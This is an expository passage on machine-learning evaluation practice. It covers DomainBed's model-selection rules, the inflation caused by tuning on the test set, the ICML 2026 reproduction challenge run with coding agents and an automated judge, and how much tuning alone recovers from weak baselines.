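- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains several models per configuration, each without one of the training domains, and scores each on the domain it missed. The configuration with the best average is then retrained on all the training domains.
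- Test-domain validation, or the oracle rule, takes the model with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the test domain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not consider the oracle rule a valid way to benchmark. They included it to see how much a better selection rule could gain, and allowed only one look at the test domain per configuration, at the last checkpoint. The table shows average accuracy over the seven datasets for ERM and six of the specialised methods:

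| Method | What it adds to ordinary training | Training-domain | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nothing | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | Matches the means and covariances of the network's features across domains | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| Mixup | Blends images from different domains | 66.7% | 63.8% | 69.0% |
| DANN | Trains a second network to guess the domain, and the first to prevent it | 66.1% | 63.4% | 67.7% |
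| IRM | Looks for features for which the same final layer is best in every domain | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to domains with larger errors | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| MMD | Matches the whole distribution of features across domains | 63.3% | 60.7% | 66.9% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method beat ERM by more than one point under any selection rule, but in their table CORAL leads by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation. None of the leads over ERM was statistically significant, though with three repetitions a real difference of that size could easily go undetected. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommended that practitioners use either CORAL, which came first under all three rules, or ERM.

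The table also shows that mixing the selection rules can favour the specialised methods. All 13 score above ERM's 66.6% when they use oracle selection and ERM uses training-domain validation. When every method uses training-domain validation, only four score above ERM, two of them by just 0.1 points.

The selection rule matters most on Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in two colours. Colour predicts the label 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third, while the digit's shape predicts it 75% of the time in all three. When the third domain is the test domain, a model that relies on colour scores higher on the training domains than one that relies on shape, so training-domain validation selects the colour model, which is the wrong one. ERM's accuracy on that test domain was 10.0%.

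IRM was designed for this kind of problem, but with training-domain validation it averaged 52.0% on Colored MNIST, about the same as ERM's 51.5%. Under the oracle rule it averaged 67.7% against 57.8%. The search had evidently produced better IRM models that the training domains gave no reason to choose. Whether IRM works on this dataset therefore depends on the selection rule, which is why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method without one is incomplete. (On the other six datasets, IRM was behind ERM even under the oracle rule.)

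### What the repository settles and what it builds in

In DomainBed, all methods share the same networks, image augmentation and number of trials, so differences in these can't explain why one method beats another. Earlier papers had used different networks, and replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's accuracy by about five points on the five datasets that use a ResNet, more than any specialised method gained over ERM on average.

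A low score in DomainBed can mean that the method is weak or that the search did not suit it. On PACS, the RSC method had a published accuracy of 87.8%, while the DomainBed version reached 85.2%, or 86.2% under the oracle rule. The original result may have benefited from a more favourable setup, or 20 random configurations may have missed the settings RSC needs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that their negative results hold only for their setting.

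The search ranges are part of that setting. The script draws IRM's penalty weight λ from 0.1 to 100,000 on a logarithmic scale, so half the draws exceed 100 and only one in six is below 1. ERM has four hyperparameters on the ResNet datasets and DANN has at least eight more, yet both get 20 trials. As in AlgoPerf, giving each method the same number of trials disadvantages those with more hyperparameters to tune, although Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that more than 20 trials did not improve the results significantly.

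The DomainBed paper doesn't make all the search ranges clear. For one setting of Group DRO, the list of ranges gives 0.1 to 10, which excludes the default of 0.01, while a code example gives 0.001 to 0.1. Readers have to check the repository to find out which range the experiments used.

Two runs of the same study could also give different rankings. With leave-one-domain-out validation, MMD ranked first of nine methods in the 2020 version, at 64.7%, and second to last of 14 in the 2021 version, at 60.7%. More than half of the drop came from DomainNet, the largest dataset, where MMD's accuracy fell from 39.3% to 23.4%, and the lower figure had a standard error of 9.5 points. Two repetitions at about 33% and one at about 4% would produce that average and standard error, so one failed repetition may have caused much of the drop.

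Later papers can copy baseline scores from a common table. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* repeats the 2021 scores for the DomainBed baselines four years later. This keeps the comparison consistent, but it also preserves the old search ranges, networks and training lengths.

### Changing the settings that DomainBed fixed

In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) kept DomainBed's default learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay, but changed settings that its search did not cover. They found that validation accuracy was often still rising when training ended, so they quadrupled the maximum number of training steps and used validation accuracy to choose when to stop. After choosing the training length, they retrained on the training and validation data together. They also started from better pretrained weights and averaged the weights over the run.

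The table shows the average accuracy of ResNet-50 on the five datasets without digit images. MIRO keeps the network's features close to those of the pretrained model, and DIWA averages the weights of several trained models.

| Training procedure | On its own | With MIRO | With DIWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.2% | 65.9% | 68.0% |
| ERM++ | 68.9% | 69.4% | 69.3% |

Better ordinary training gained 4.7 points and reduced DIWA's benefit from 3.8 points to 0.4. Some of that reduction is expected, because ERM++ already averages weights. Both specialised methods still improved slightly on ERM++ when combined with it, so the ranking did not fully reverse.

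Teterwak and colleagues say that ERM++ outperforms all earlier methods, the best of which, MIRO combined with another form of weight averaging, scored 68.1%. But that method had neither the better starting weights nor the final retraining on validation data. Without the retraining, ERM++ scores 67.7%, slightly less than its rival. (The same table also repeats MMD's 23.4% on DomainNet from 2021.)

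The pretrained weights are a deeper problem because they may already contain much of what the benchmark is supposed to test. DomainBed's ResNets start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) froze these weights and trained only the last layer. On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects, this gave 67.9% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for training the whole network, and beat ten of DomainBed's 13 specialised methods. On the sketches in PACS, which look very different from ImageNet photos, the frozen network got 45.9% and the fully trained one 77.1%.

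A method can therefore do well on some test domains just by preserving what the network learned in pretraining. Yu and colleagues reran ten methods from weights pretrained without labels and, on larger datasets, from random weights, and report that the rankings changed. They also point out that DomainBed doesn't prevent researchers from using test results to narrow the search ranges before they run the standard search with training-domain validation.

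Newer pretrained models have made the problem worse. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear classifier on features from CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned web images, reached 98.6% on PACS, compared with 85.5% for DomainBed's ERM. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) divided DomainBed's test images by how well pretraining had covered them. Recent methods did very well on the well-covered images, but every method tested struggled on the rest.

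Results from 2026 show that the ranking still depends on who runs the baselines. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports results on four of DomainBed's datasets, with the same type of network and training-domain validation. ERM averages 59.8%, the same as in DomainBed's 2021 table, but CORAL drops from 61.0% to 58.1% and DANN from 58.6% to 52.2%. CORAL, which was ahead of ERM in 2021, is now behind it. DomainBed corrected weak ERM baselines, but here the specialised methods are the ones that score below their earlier results. (MMD gets only 20.5% on DomainNet, with little spread, so its collapse in 2021 may not have been a one-off.) A newer method, SAGM, beats ERM with an average of 61.9%, but ERM reaches the same average with a different network, DeiT-S.

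*Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists both copied and rerun scores. On Terra Incognita, a dataset of wildlife photos from four camera locations, the copied scores are 46.1% for ERM and 56.4% for IB-ERM, a specialised variant. The reruns gave 49.0% and 50.3%, so IB-ERM's lead fell from 10.3 points to 1.3. The copied scores may come from different selection rules. In DomainBed, switching from training-domain validation to the oracle rule raised ERM's score on this dataset from 46.1% to 53.0%.

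Results also depend on whether the pretrained network stays frozen. The new method in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) improves average accuracy by 2.1 to 4.2 points on three datasets when the network is frozen. When the whole network is trained, the method scores 95.0% on the photos in PACS, against 95.1% for ERM and 95.2% for IRM. Photos are only one test domain, and an easy one for a network pretrained on photos, so the method may still help on harder domains.

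GOOD's *Leaderboard*, from a related benchmark for graph data, now uses larger hyperparameter ranges and averages ten runs per result. HAROOD, a DomainBed-inspired benchmark for recognizing human activities from sensor data, compares methods on several networks. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) notes that performance there can vary substantially with the network.

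### Tuning on the test set

The oracle rule tunes on the test set, which textbooks forbid. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measures how much this practice distorts ordinary benchmarks, where validation and test data come from the same source. The paper also shows that the practice is common. PyTorch's official ImageNet example keeps the checkpoint that does best on the same images used to compute the reported score. The developers of the language models BERT and RoBERTa did much the same on GLUE, a collection of language tasks whose official test labels are not public.

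The experiment covered five datasets, with eight models on each. For every model, Fregonara and colleagues made 30 runs, each with a new random split of the data, and trained 30 random configurations per run, or 36,000 models in all. From the same 30 trained models, they chose one by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy, and calculated:

gap = test accuracy of the model chosen on the test set − test accuracy of the model chosen on the validation set

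The gap can't be negative, because the model chosen on the test set has the highest test accuracy of the 30. In the table, the ranges cover the eight models, and the spread is the standard deviation between runs. The second-to-last column shows how many models overtook another when only one of the two was tuned on the test set, and the last column shows how many did when both were.

| Dataset | Test examples | Average gap, in points | Spread between runs | Overtook, one test-tuned | Overtook, both test-tuned |
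|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 736 | 0.72–1.56 | 1.76–2.54 | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 11,040 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.21–0.29 | 1 | 0 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 509 | 1.26–2.81 | 1.75–2.73 | 5 | 0 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 750 | 0.99–1.58 | 1.21–1.41 | 5 | 1 |
| CoLA (grammatical sentences) | 1,763 | 0.20–0.85 | 0.76–0.97 | 4 | 1 |

The gap was largest on the smallest test set and smallest on the largest, as expected if luck caused it. It also disappeared when Fregonara and colleagues tested the chosen CIFAR-10 models on 2,000 new images. Models chosen on the test set averaged 86.12%, and those chosen on the validation set averaged 86.16%.

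Mixing the two kinds of tuning was clearly unfair, since 18 of the 40 models overtook a competitor just by being tuned on the test set. When all models were tuned on the test set, only two overtook a competitor, and in both cases the competitor was almost equally good. The best model stayed the same on every dataset.

Fregonara and colleagues describe the inflation as small because the gap was below the spread between runs in 35 of 40 cases. That comparison understates the problem, because tuning on the test set always pushes the score up, and averaging over more runs reduces the noise but not the gap. On RTE, a gap of one to three points could be a paper's entire claimed improvement.

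The stable rankings are averages over 30 runs, which is impractical for most benchmark papers. Within a single run, tuning everything on the test set changed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs of models, depending on the dataset. This was only about 40% to 50% of the reordering between two runs with validation tuning.

The result also depends on giving each model the same number of tuning trials, here 30, because a method with more trials would have more chances of a lucky test score. Fregonara and colleagues tested only random search and warn that tuning by hand or with an automatic tuner, where each result influences the next trial, could produce larger gaps.

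The finding also does not carry over to DomainBed. When validation and test data come from the same source, tuning on the test set mostly exploits luck, which helps all models about equally. Tuning on a different test domain provides information about that domain, which some methods can use better than others. On Colored MNIST, the oracle rule raised IRM's accuracy by 15.7 points but ERM's by only 6.3.

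Fregonara and colleagues don't want to make test tuning normal, so they advise authors who do it to say so and to compare test-tuned results only with other test-tuned results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had made a similar recommendation for oracle results in 2020, and had also recommended limiting access to the test domain. The advice is useful when a new method has to be compared with published test-tuned scores, because tuning it on validation data would put it at a disadvantage. But it works only if the older papers disclosed both that they tuned on the test set and how many configurations they tried.

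Authors who train the models themselves can avoid the choice by setting aside some training data for validation and reporting both scores. The paired experiment shows that this takes no extra training runs, because both scores can come from the same trained models.

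## The ICML 2026 reproductions: what rerunning released code can check

In most of the earlier cases, someone found the weak baseline by retraining it with different settings. Reproducibility projects usually take a paper's claims instead, run any released code, and check whether the results match. The largest such project took place in July and August 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, invited people to test papers from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) with coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs on their own.

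According to Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants published 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days. A logbook is a public record of the commands, code and results behind an attempt. Participants verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and fully reproduced 266 papers (12%). In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested. At least 26% of the papers therefore fall into neither group. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers. Abid attributes many of the inconclusive cases to missing code or data and to tests on too small a scale.

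Abid also gives a total of 35,908 claims, which probably counts a claim once for each team that tested it. The total works out to 5.3 claims per logbook, about as many as the leading participants' logbooks covered, whereas counting each claim only once would mean 16 per paper.

### How the challenge scored a claim

The organizers listed claims for each paper. Their guide for agents, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, does not explain how they extracted them. The agent gave each claim its own page in the logbook and recorded its experiments there. If a paper had no code, the agent had to write its own. An automated judge then read the logbook and gave each claim a verdict, for which Hugging Face (2026) awarded points:

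| Verdict | Points |
|---|---|
| Full reproduction | 2 |
| Full falsification | 2 |
| Toy reproduction, at reduced scale or scope | 1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

Awarding equal points for both full verdicts was sensible, since participants gained no advantage by agreeing with a paper. But the ranking used total points, so it also rewarded speed. A commenter replying to ProCreations, who came second, rebuilt the leaderboard from its public files and found that the leader had 363 logbooks covering 1,941 claims, or about 100 claims a day. At that rate, nobody could look closely at how each baseline had been trained.

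Participants could also see the verdicts and revise their logbooks until the deadline. In one published record, *Claude Code traces preview*, the instructions to an agent list the verdicts on a paper's five claims, which had earned 5 out of 10 points, and set a target of "+5 points". The organizers wanted participants to do more work on inconclusive claims, but a participant could also tailor that work to what the judge would accept.

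The same commenter found that one language model, GLM-5.2, had judged every logbook, and that 405 claims in 240 papers had been both verified and falsified. One of these claims was a mathematical statement about a range of values that included the endpoint 2/3. ProCreations tested the endpoint at 60 network widths and found that the statement failed. Another participant tested four smaller values at three widths and found that it held. The judge accepted both logbooks because each one's evidence supported its own conclusion. Since each verdict applies to a logbook, opposite verdicts on one paper don't necessarily mean that the judge made a mistake.

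Some falsifications were wrong. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, mention one that the organizers withdrew because the participant had compared running times in different units. The confirmed problems that Abid lists include a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function that differed between the paper and its code, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, which are added to make texts equal in length. Authors had begun to correct some of these problems.

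### Small budgets and small experiments

The guide told agents to run at least one substantial experiment for every empirical claim where this was feasible. Hugging Face offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who applied. SAI, a startup co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, attempted full reruns of the 168 papers that ICML had picked for talks. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) ("OpenAI researcher: none of us read papers any more") reports that SAI's median cost was about $8,900 per paper and that 17 papers cost more than $100,000 each.

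With $20, a participant could check a proof or a small experiment but not a long training run. One logbook, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, tested a paper on handling long texts by giving ten maths problems to an unmodified commercial model. It called the results "directionally consistent" with the claim "at toy scale". Another, the *Falsification logbook*, rechecked the arithmetic in a paper on relational reasoning without running a model, and declared all six claims false. For example, the paper had reported a 45% drop in performance between two levels of difficulty, but its data gave 35%. That is a real error and took only a few seconds to find, but the models still got worse on the harder problems.

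Shrinking an experiment can also make a comparison less fair, because the best settings can change with model size, as Wen and colleagues found for AdamW's learning rate. If an agent shrinks the model but keeps the published settings, those settings may suit one method better than the other.

### Raff's 255 papers and other counts

For *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Edward Raff tried to implement 255 papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 63.5% of them. When he asked the authors for help, he succeeded 85% of the time if they gave it and 4% of the time if they did not answer.

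Authors who reply may also have kept better records, so their help may not explain the whole difference. Still, an author can supply a missing learning rate or explain an ambiguous step, and someone who reimplements a baseline without that help may compare a new method with a broken copy of the old one.

Other projects have reported much lower success rates. In the first reproducibility challenge, held for ICLR 2018, 32.7% of the reported attempts on 95 papers reproduced most of the work, according to *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* (2021). SAI completed 105 reruns and reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight papers.

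| Project | Papers | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raff, 2019 | 255 | A new implementation that worked without the authors' code | 63.5% |
| ICLR challenge, 2018 | 95 | Reproducing most of the work | 32.7% of attempts |
| SAI, 2026 | 105 | Reproducing more than 80% of the claims | 8% |
| ICML challenge, 2026 | 2,226 | Reproducing the paper fully | 12% |

These numbers don't show that papers have become less reproducible. Raff spent years on his sample and chose the papers himself, while most participants in the ICML challenge had a few weeks and little computing power. An attempt abandoned for lack of money lowers the success rate as much as one that proved a paper wrong.

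Dong and colleagues found that one can conclude little from a failed run alone. They used an AI agent to check 133 tables and figures in 36 papers accepted by a small conference, STAI-X 2026. Of the 85 unsuccessful checks, 68 gave no reason to ask the authors for anything, for instance because the authors had already said that the data were private or that the full experiment took too long. Three of the 48 successful checks still needed a clarification or repair. After human review, the agent's findings led to 20 requests. The authors' answers and further checks settled all of them, though some results remained unverified.

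### The NeurIPS checklist

In 2019, Joelle Pineau, who had led the ICLR challenge, and her colleagues introduced a reproducibility programme at the NeurIPS conference. It combined a policy that encouraged authors to release their code, a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers, and a checklist for authors. The checklist had items on the range of hyperparameters considered, how authors chose the best configuration, the number of training runs and the computing equipment. It had no item on whether the baselines had received as much tuning as the new method.

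Some reviewers found the answers useful, but conferences rarely check them against the code. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues did so for 100 randomly chosen papers, using an AI agent to compare each paper with its repository. Code was available for 87 of the papers. The agent found the code behind every result it traced for only 8 of the 100. It reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code and differences between a paper's description and its code. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of these findings and judged 10% wrong or trivial.

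This kind of reading can find problems that a rerun would repeat. Rerunning the forecasting script with the "drop last" option would have dropped the same test windows and reproduced the published error, but someone comparing the script with the paper's description of the test set could have noticed that some windows were missing.

The volunteer challenge continues, and in 2026 it is an official NeurIPS track. *MLRC 2026* (ML Reproducibility Challenge, 2026) lists 16 papers to be presented in Sydney on 10 December, all of which the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* had already accepted. The audit by Iversen and colleagues won the best paper award.

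Another prizewinner, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, goes beyond rerunning code and re-examines min-p, a popular method for choosing the next word when a language model writes text. It concludes that min-p does not beat older methods on the original benchmarks once the comparison controls for the amount of hyperparameter tuning.

### Why a verified claim can rest on a weak baseline

A faithful rerun keeps the baseline's inherited settings, so it can confirm the result of an unfair comparison. For example, a participant who reran the original Peptides-struct experiments would have found the graph transformer GPS far ahead of the GCN, and the judge would have had good reason to accept that claim as verified. The lead disappeared only when Tönshoff and colleagues retrained the GCN.

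The challenge's rules did not forbid participants from tuning a baseline and reporting that the new method's lead disappeared. But tuning takes many training runs, while a rerun takes one and earns the same two points. It is also unclear whether such a result would count as a falsification, because "Our method outperforms the baselines in our experiments" remains true of those experiments even if a better learning rate would reverse the order.

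A rerun may not train the baseline. Dong and colleagues point out that some scripts rebuild a table from numbers saved earlier, and that the released implementation of a baseline may differ from the one used in the paper. In the first case, the numbers will match however the saved scores were produced.

Some papers leave out a strong baseline or give it too little weight. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) discusses a paper that won an award at ICML 2022 for a new way to protect the privacy of training data. Other researchers contested the paper, partly because the standard method already gave better accuracy and privacy, which rerunning the winning paper's code would not have revealed.

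### How much does tuning alone recover?

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, tested how far published models are from their best by having coding agents try to improve them on 20 scientific benchmarks, with tasks such as forecasting the carbon stored in forests and identifying molecules. They first reproduced the best published model on each benchmark. Each agent then had 12 hours and eight H200 graphics processors to improve it, without access to the test data. Every model improved under at least one of the four agents. The best agent on average, Claude Opus 4.6, raised scores by 10.4%.

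The source papers used only fixed hyperparameters for ten of the 20 models and tuned the other ten, seven of them through an explicit search. If under-tuning were the main weakness of published models, a hyperparameter search should recover most of the agents' gains.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on six benchmarks. They gave Claude Opus the same time and processors but allowed it to change only the hyperparameters listed in the model's configuration, using random search or an automatic tuner. The table compares its improvement with the average of four runs in which it could change anything:

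| Benchmark | Hyperparameters in the source paper | Free to change anything | Tuning only | Share recovered by tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART-Eval (DNA) | Fixed | 6.1% | 2.7% | 44% |
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | Fixed | 7.5% | 3.5% | 47% |
| ATAT (astronomical events) | Tuned | 0.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | Tuned | 11.6% | 1.4% | 12% |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | Tuned | 45.9% | 4.3% | 9% |
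| PFDelta (power grids) | Tuned | 47.9% | 4.6% | 10% |

Tuning recovered nearly half of the gain on the two models with fixed settings and about a tenth on three of the four already tuned ones. The gains on ATAT are too small to tell from chance. Tuning improved the untuned models by 2.7% and 3.5% and the already tuned ones by up to 4.6%, so the results don't show that untuned models had more to gain from it. The shares differ mainly because the agent found much larger improvements of other kinds on Mars-Bench and PFDelta. Percentage gains in different metrics are also hard to compare, and eight of the ten models with fixed settings were not tested.

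The larger improvements came from changes that no search over existing settings could have found. On PFDelta, the agent added the quantity that the benchmark measures to the training loss. On Mars-Bench, much of the gain came from replacing the published model's object detector, RetinaNet, with Faster R-CNN, which is two years older. The Mars-Bench baseline was weak in a different way, because a well-known method would have beaten the published best score.

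So tuning in the narrow sense explains a small part of these agents' gains, but a baseline can be weak for other reasons, such as the GCN's linear prediction head on the peptide datasets.

On MassSpecGym, a benchmark for identifying molecules, the published model found the correct molecule 14.64% of the time. Its checkpoint was the one with the lowest validation loss, which stopped improving very early. When Zhong and colleagues reproduced the model, they chose the checkpoint by the share of correct molecules in the validation data instead, and the score rose to 16.14%. Their agent, Claude Opus, then raised it to 17.37%. More than half of the total improvement therefore came before the agent started, and Zhong and colleagues attribute that part to checkpoint selection. The agent's reported gain of 7.6% excludes it because that gain is relative to 16.14%.

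The correction had the opposite effect on CarbonGlobe, the forest benchmark, which had chosen its checkpoints on the test set. Choosing them on a validation set held out from the training data raised the error from 0.571 to 0.604.

These 20 models are also not typical baselines. Zhong and colleagues started from the best result on each benchmark, and several of the models were the source paper's own new method, which its authors had a strong reason to train well. Authors probably put less effort into training an older method that they include only for comparison, so further tuning may improve its score more.

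Even the small gains from tuning are large enough to change which method wins in a benchmark paper. On DART-Eval, two of the other agents, Codex and Gemini, improved the model by only 0.6% with full freedom to change it. If a paper had presented either result as a new method, it would have beaten the model at its fixed settings. But tuning the old model gave a gain more than four times as large, so the tuned model would have beaten the new method.
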